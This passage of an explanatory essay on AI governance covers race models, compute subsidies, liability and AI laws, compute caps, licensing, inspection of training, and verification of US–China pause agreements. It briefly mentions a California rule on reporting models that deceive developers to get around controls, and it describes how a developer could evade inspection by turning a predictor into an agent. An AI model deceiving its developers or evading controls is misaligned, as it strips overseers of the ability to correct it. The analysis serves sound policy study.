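*p* = *b* × *X*ₚ^*β*  and  *s* = *a* × *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

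The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and *θ* sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer with a larger share of total performance is more likely to win the market, but everybody loses if there is a disaster.

When all developers are alike and safety gets harder quickly enough (*θ* greater than *α*/*β*), making compute more expensive for everyone improves safety, and a general subsidy makes it worse. This is because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, doubling raises the odds by 19% if *θ* is 0.5, but lowers them by 16% if *θ* is 1.5.

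The second finding is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of a disaster arbitrarily small. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its subsidized compute for safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also valued greater performance for its own sake might use the subsidy to improve performance instead.

The third finding is about which developer should get a modest subsidy when one is better than its rival at turning compute into performance. If performance makes safety much harder, subsidising the stronger developer is usually better, because a larger lead puts it under less pressure. Subsidising the weaker one narrows the gap and leads both to neglect safety. If safety and performance conflict little, subsidising the weaker developer can be better, since it no longer has to neglect safety to catch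 up. If they conflict very strongly, subsidising neither can be best.

The fourth finding is that subsidising the more careful developer, meaning the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, often lowers overall safety if it is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The rival takes more risks to keep up, and the careful developer doesn't add enough safety to compensate. If the rival received the subsidy instead, it would feel less pressure, and the careful developer wouldn't cut its own safety as much in response. Subsidising the careful developer typically becomes the better policy when its rival thinks safety is almost effortless, at least if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Such a rival neglects safety anyway, so the priority is to keep it from winning.

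These findings come from computer checks of many combinations of values rather than a proof. The answer can also change with the definition of "careful". If it means expecting a disaster to do more harm, helping the less careful developer is better in many cases.

Developers receive all these subsidies whatever they build. Giving B $11 billion of free compute would not change its comparison of the two designs, because B would receive the compute with either one. Paying B the same $11 billion only for the safer design would close the gap. The plain-language summary of the model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, similarly concludes that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a change in price alone.

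### Rewards and penalties between rivals

Developers can also put pressure on one another. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race between pairs of developers. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and bears a cost *c* each round, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s* without that cost. Each round they share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, the payoffs in each round are the same as in the laboratory race described earlier. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize far larger than these amounts, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *r*.

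Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average if (1 − *r*) × *s* is greater than 1. At a speed of 1.5, that means a risk below 33%. Each developer's own incentive is different. Suppose it is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. By playing safe, it gets half the prize against the first and nothing against the second. By playing unsafe, it gets the whole prize against the first and half against the second, and gets it sooner. Safe development is then the better bet only if

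1/2 > (1 − *r*) × *s* × 3/2

which requires a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off safe, but imitation of whoever is doing best leads them to unsafe development.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, though doing so also slows the safe developers. If the penalty stops the rival completely, safe development prevails at every risk level from 33% to 78%, even when the punisher has to stop as well. Weaker penalties succeed in only part of that range. But a penalty that is severe and barely slows the punisher can also suppress unsafe development when the risk is below 33%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

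Safe developers can instead help each other go faster. This improves matters only if the help speeds up the recipient more than it slows the helper. If it speeds up the recipient by 3 and slows the helper by 1.5, the risk above which helping beats unsafe development falls from 78% to 44%. Developers who accept help without giving any do better still, so helpers remain rare, though their presence makes it easier for other safe developers to take over. A government that offered rewards wouldn't have this problem, because it isn't in the race. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, since rewards don't over-regulate, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

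That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. Under that assumption, a ban on projects with a 30% chance of disaster counts as over-regulation. If the disaster could kill outsiders, a much smaller risk would justify a penalty.

### Public money

Governments can also pay for research that makes a safer design cheaper. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises them to fund work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. Companies already have reason to fund research that makes their products more useful, so public money might only replace theirs.

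Guest and colleagues also warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a system would earn its developer $30 billion and bring the world $100 billion of benefits, while a catastrophe would again cost the developer $500 billion and the world $50 trillion. The developer releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 6%, but the world gains only if the chance is below 0.2%. Research that cuts the risk from 10% to 2% therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues recommend giving regulators the power to block such a release.

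Public funding is modest. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, had reached £27 million by February 2026, including contributions from companies and charities. Neither could cover a safety tax of billions of dollars, though either might help researchers reduce that tax.

Government purchasing could do more, as the US Navy's did for the light-water reactor. A government could promise to buy a safer system once it met a published standard, and would pay only if a developer built one. So far, the largest public customers have been buying agents. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, with the stated aim of developing agentic AI for national security. The four contracts could be worth several times as much as the two British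 programmes combined.

### Do existing laws favour a safer design?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating such an incentive. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Officials can also impose these duties on models below the threshold, based on criteria that include autonomy and access to tools. A small, passive predictor is therefore less likely to face the duties than a small agent, but a large predictor faces the same ones as a large agent. Fines for failing to meet the duties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, but a company that meets them may still build agents. Aguirre criticizes the Act for exempting military AI and for not treating superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

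A separate EU directive on defective products is closer to his liability scheme. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software, and lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. They still have to show that the product was defective, and the directive gives no safe harbour to narrow or passive systems.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois has also relied on disclosure and audits. None of these laws gives a developer lighter duties for choosing a predictor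 over an agent. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic would like checks on AI to be mandatory. A mandatory check favours a safer design only if that design can pass it more easily.

Disclosure could still affect the choice indirectly. California requires developers to report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Insurers need records of this kind to price coverage, and Weil's juries would need them to recognise a near miss. A design that never pursues goals of its own should lead to fewer such reports.

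## Can the dangerous design be put out of reach?

With only incentives in place, developer B can still accept the consequences and build the unsafe design. To rule that out, a government has to forbid the design and control something B needs to build it.

### A limit on computing power

In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes controlling compute. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it abroad, but the chips behind the largest AI systems are expensive, and only a few companies can make them. He wants governments to cap the total calculations that go into a model's output at 10²⁷, counting both training and use, and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ calculations per second. The first cap limits how capable a model can become, and the second limits how much thinking it can do in a given time.

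At first, developers would send a regulator quarterly estimates for every model above a hundredth of either limit. Later, the chips would produce the records themselves. Many phones already contain security hardware that makes them useless if stolen. AI chips could use similar hardware to report their location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a licensed number of calculations until the regulator renews permission. Aguirre expects checking to mostly involve a handful of large companies.

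A developer could still try to build a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. But it relies on a single analysis for this estimate and says that deliberate concealment needs more study. Even if a data centre of this size stayed hidden, it would need about eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ calculations, because an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training.

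Better algorithms gradually remove this protection. The table assumes, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Calculations needed for a system that first took 10²⁷ | Time on 10,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 8 years |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 5 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 months |

A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would then have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and faster chips would shrink them further. Aguirre acknowledges both problems and adds that the amount of compute might one day hardly matter, in which case governments would need rules based on what a system can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines more broadly which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to.

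The limit would also constrain companies more now than when Aguirre proposed it in early 2025. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 H100s would reach it in nine and a half months. OpenAI trained Astra on more chips than that, and probably on faster ones, so the largest models may already be close to the limit. A government that adopted it now would be asking companies to stop at roughly their current scale.

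### Licences and safety cases

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so Aguirre would also require licences. The developer of a modest system would only have to notify the regulator. At the top tier, a developer would have to supply quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development began. Independent groups and government agencies would audit the safety case. Nobody can currently supply such guarantees for a very capable general agent, so the top-tier rules would in effect ban such agents until somebody can.

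In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues for something similar within countries. (He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) He thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that the system meets clear standards.

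The auditor could be wrong. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from investigating crashes, and an auditor of very capable AI would have no such record. A licence also binds only developers in the country that requires it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a well-meant rule can therefore backfire. He adds a less careful foreign rival to his model of AI development. Suppose the leading country sets a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and slows its own development whenever it reaches that ceiling. Without a rival, this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival developing AI as fast as it can, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly in the late stages, when systems are most dangerous, and that gives the rival time to catch up.

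Other domestic rules do better in the same model. If the leader holds capability research at 5% of its compute throughout and puts 25% into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. This rule spreads the delay over the whole period, and safety research benefits from it early.

### Could an inspector tell a safe design from an unsafe one?

Suppose developer A is training a predictor like Scientist AI and developer B is training an agent, each using the same chips and the same amount of electricity. An inspector who checked only the chips and the electricity meter could not tell the projects apart, and a limit on compute would stop both or neither. Bengio wants to train his predictor at the scale of the leading systems, so a limit low enough to stop dangerous agents would probably stop the predictor too. Such a limit would keep B from building the most dangerous agents, but it would give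 B no reason to switch designs.

To favour the safer design, the inspector has to know what happens during training. One of the chip features on Aguirre's list could help by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model came from particular code and data and a stated amount of compute. With that proof, the inspector could check that A's dataset was fixed in advance and that no step rewarded the model for the effects of its answers, both of which LawZero's scheme requires.

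That would improve on counting chips, but B could get around it. B's dataset might include millions of records of agents at work, and a model trained only to predict those records would also learn to behave like the agents. LawZero's labels for facts and claims are meant to prevent such imitation, but the inspector would then have to check the labels in a dataset far too large for people to read.

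The inspection would also have to continue after training. As the concert example showed, a few pages of code can turn a finished predictor into an agent, and so can further training that takes a small fraction of the original compute. If the predictor runs only on licensed chips, a regulator can make permission depend on how the developer uses it, but the regulator loses that control once somebody has a copy on other hardware.

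Developers and governments may also refuse to let inspectors see this much, since training code and data are among a company's most valuable secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block verification before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Safeguarded AI would be easier to inspect, but rerunning its certificate check confirms only that a particular controller meets its specification. It doesn't reveal what else the developer has built with the same chips.

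### What restraint adds to safety research

Carlsmith thinks that people who doubt governments can enforce such limits would be mistaken to put all their effort into safer designs. In an earlier essay, he describes every developer as having a *safety range*, which extends to the most powerful systems it could build safely, and a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built so far. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Safety research extends the range, and *capability restraint* holds back the frontier. A developer also has to evaluate risks well enough to know where the range ends.

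Suppose that a developer's safety range ends at 100 on some scale of capability and grows by 5 a month, while its best system is at 80 and improves by 10 a month. The system leaves the safe range after four months. If researchers then discover a safer design that extends the range to 160 straight away, counting from the same starting point, the developer has sixteen months instead of four. This is a large gain, but the developer still has to slow down eventually, unless the discovery also makes later safety research faster. (The numbers are invented.)

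Carlsmith adds in a note that a developer who can build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way of building it. Extending the range of systems a developer can build safely therefore isn't enough, even if the developer stays within that range.

A single developer can restrain itself by using its lead over rivals to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this without anyone's agreement, but only until the lead runs out. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use, though the developers who stay in still pose the danger it wanted to avoid. To get more time than one developer's lead provides, developers have to slow down together.

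The strictest version, a halt to nearly all AI development, would be the simplest to describe and perhaps to check. But it would also stop much of the safety research it was meant to make time for. A rule that allowed this research would have to distinguish it from ordinary AI development, which raises the inspector's problem again.

Carlsmith also thinks restraint can do harm. International limits could concentrate control over AI in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. A badly designed pause could cause a political backlash, and progress that built up during it could then arrive faster than society could adapt. He still wants governments to be able to stop AI development if they have to, which he calls "building the brakes". But he disagrees with people who want AI safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign only for restraint.

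### Does a safe design make limits easier to agree?

The research reactors give some support to the hope that a safe substitute would make a ban on the unsafe kind easier to accept. Each new low-enriched fuel led the United States to tighten its export limits.

Three versions of the argument require different steps, in different orders. In Aguirre's version, the United States and China first decide, each for its own reasons, that nobody could control a superintelligence. They then agree on limits and on ways to check them. Tool AI makes the limits acceptable because it provides most of the benefits, but the two governments can sign before such a system is finished.

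The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, argued in 2024 that countries could begin without a treaty. Each would set safety standards for AI, as it does for aircraft and medicines, and companies would have to show that their systems met them. Nobody could release a system without a quantitative guarantee that people could control it. The United States and China would both have a selfish reason to adopt such standards, since neither wants to lose control of its own AI. Both could also keep improving the tools that met the standards.

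Readers objected that somebody could use a powerful tool to build an agent. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would also ban entirely unrestricted assistants. But he defines a tool as an AI that people can control, so his argument depends on whether anyone can guarantee control over systems useful enough to satisfy both countries.

ARIA's gatekeeper plan required a demonstration first, and the agency dropped the plan before it had one. So none of the three versions has had a real test.

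A rival that wants military superiority is the obvious difficulty. Carlsmith gives an example that helps to show when it would be decisive. Suppose that if your country rushes to build superintelligence while the other waits, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise your country dominates the world. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the result is a world order somewhere between your dominance and theirs. If dominance is worth 1 to you and the shared order is worth *v*, waiting is better when

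0.9 × *v* > 0.5 × 1

or when *v* is more than about 0.56. A government that values a shared order at 70% of its own dominance would wait, as long as it expected the other to wait. A government that values it at 40% would rush. A safe system for scientific research would do little to change the second government's mind, just as a power station couldn't give North Korea the protection it wanted from a bomb.

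Carlsmith's broader and more hopeful point is that, if the danger is great enough, AI development is closer to a *stag hunt* than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Two countries that expect each other to rush may then cause the race that both wanted to avoid. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would rush in any case, and it wouldn't want an agreement that slowed everyone down.

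One reader told Tegmark that people who fear a permanent dictatorship more than a loss of control have a reason to race. Tegmark answered that it still makes no sense to build something nobody can control, and that nuclear deterrence would continue to discourage conquest. His answer is strong as long as nobody knows how to control such a system. Once a country believes it does, it may conclude that it can win the race and survive. A safe design could then weaken the case for restraint by removing the reason that even a ruthless government had to hold back.

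### How long could an agreement last?

Gan's paper provides a way to compare these effects. It starts from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

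In Gan's example, one country leads and another follows six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year. A longer pause requires both countries to stop, and each must then be able to respond if the other secretly starts again.

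The time available for that response shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap in capability between the two countries stays the same. The pause stops AI research but not the construction of data centres, so compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs twelve months to catch up, one that cheats after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7 months.

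Gan then asks when both countries would keep to the agreement voluntarily. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and isn't caught in time gets 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Let *m* be the average number of such discoveries per month and *w* the response window in months. The chance of escaping discovery is e^(−*mw*), so a cheat can expect

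1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This is no better than 2.5 if *mw* is at least 0.383, which gives inspectors at least a 32% chance of discovering the cheating in time. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. So *m* can be at most 0.056, and the window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's window is shorter than that. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

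The agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much. A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement to 10.9 months. A rival with the same compute as the leader is harder to deter, because it catches up in 4.4 months even if it starts six months behind. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement with such a rival can't begin.

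The same formulas give a rough idea of how a safe design would affect the agreement. Gan's paper doesn't include the last two cases in the table.

| Case | Payoff if both pause | Payoff if both race | Shortest workable window | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 2.5 | 1.0 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Safe systems make the pause more useful | 2.7 | 1.0 | 4.1 months | Month 31.8 |
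| A safety method cuts the risk of catastrophe in a race from 40% to 30% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 10.3 months | Just before month 6 |

(After month 31.8 of the planned 36, the pause ends too soon for a cheat to draw level.)

In the second case, a safe substitute does what Aguirre and ARIA hoped, because it makes pausing more valuable. It adds little for a country that races, since that country already has powerful AI. If safe systems were just as valuable to a country that raced or cheated, all the payoffs would rise together, and the agreement would last no longer than before. Sharing the benefits of safe AI only with countries that keep the agreement would make it last longer.

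In the third case, the method makes the race less frightening, though still three times as dangerous as the pause, and the agreement lasts less than a third as long. So whether a safety advance helps depends on whether countries can use it only during the pause or also in a race. Gan's own proposal applies only during the pause. If both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

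Deterring cheating can require a race to be somewhat safe, though. When Gan uses the risks from his own scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe at the start. The leader would rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can last from then until month 10.4.

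Gan chose the payoffs, so these dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that drawing level for a time is valuable in itself, since in this example the leader would still reach the final goal first after restarting. The shrinking window is the more reliable result. It suggests that a direct remedy is to stop adding chips during the pause, but this would require much more of both countries than stopping research.

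### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", took up the same theme. Anthropic was able to take the first step alone and has done so. The second may need the government's help, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

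Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies agreed to:

- monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and keep them from gaining access to systems in unintended ways;
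- have an internal team make sure that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of the board review the results.

The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open turning the steps into law. Gan points out that even then, each company could choose its own pace. Each could also choose its design, since an agent and a predictor could both pass through all four layers.

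Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. These are the first deadlines that outsiders can hold them to, though the companies still set the standards themselves.

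President Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. According to Baker Botts, the force will consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Its conclusions could matter for Aguirre's and Weil's proposals, but neither the force nor the Accord puts any design off limits.

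Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in September to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave on 10 November ahead of a planned summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control.

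A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it depends on each government reporting its own incidents, and a government secretly building a forbidden system would have no reason to report it. Detecting such a system would require Plan A's chip counts and inspections, which neither government has publicly proposed.
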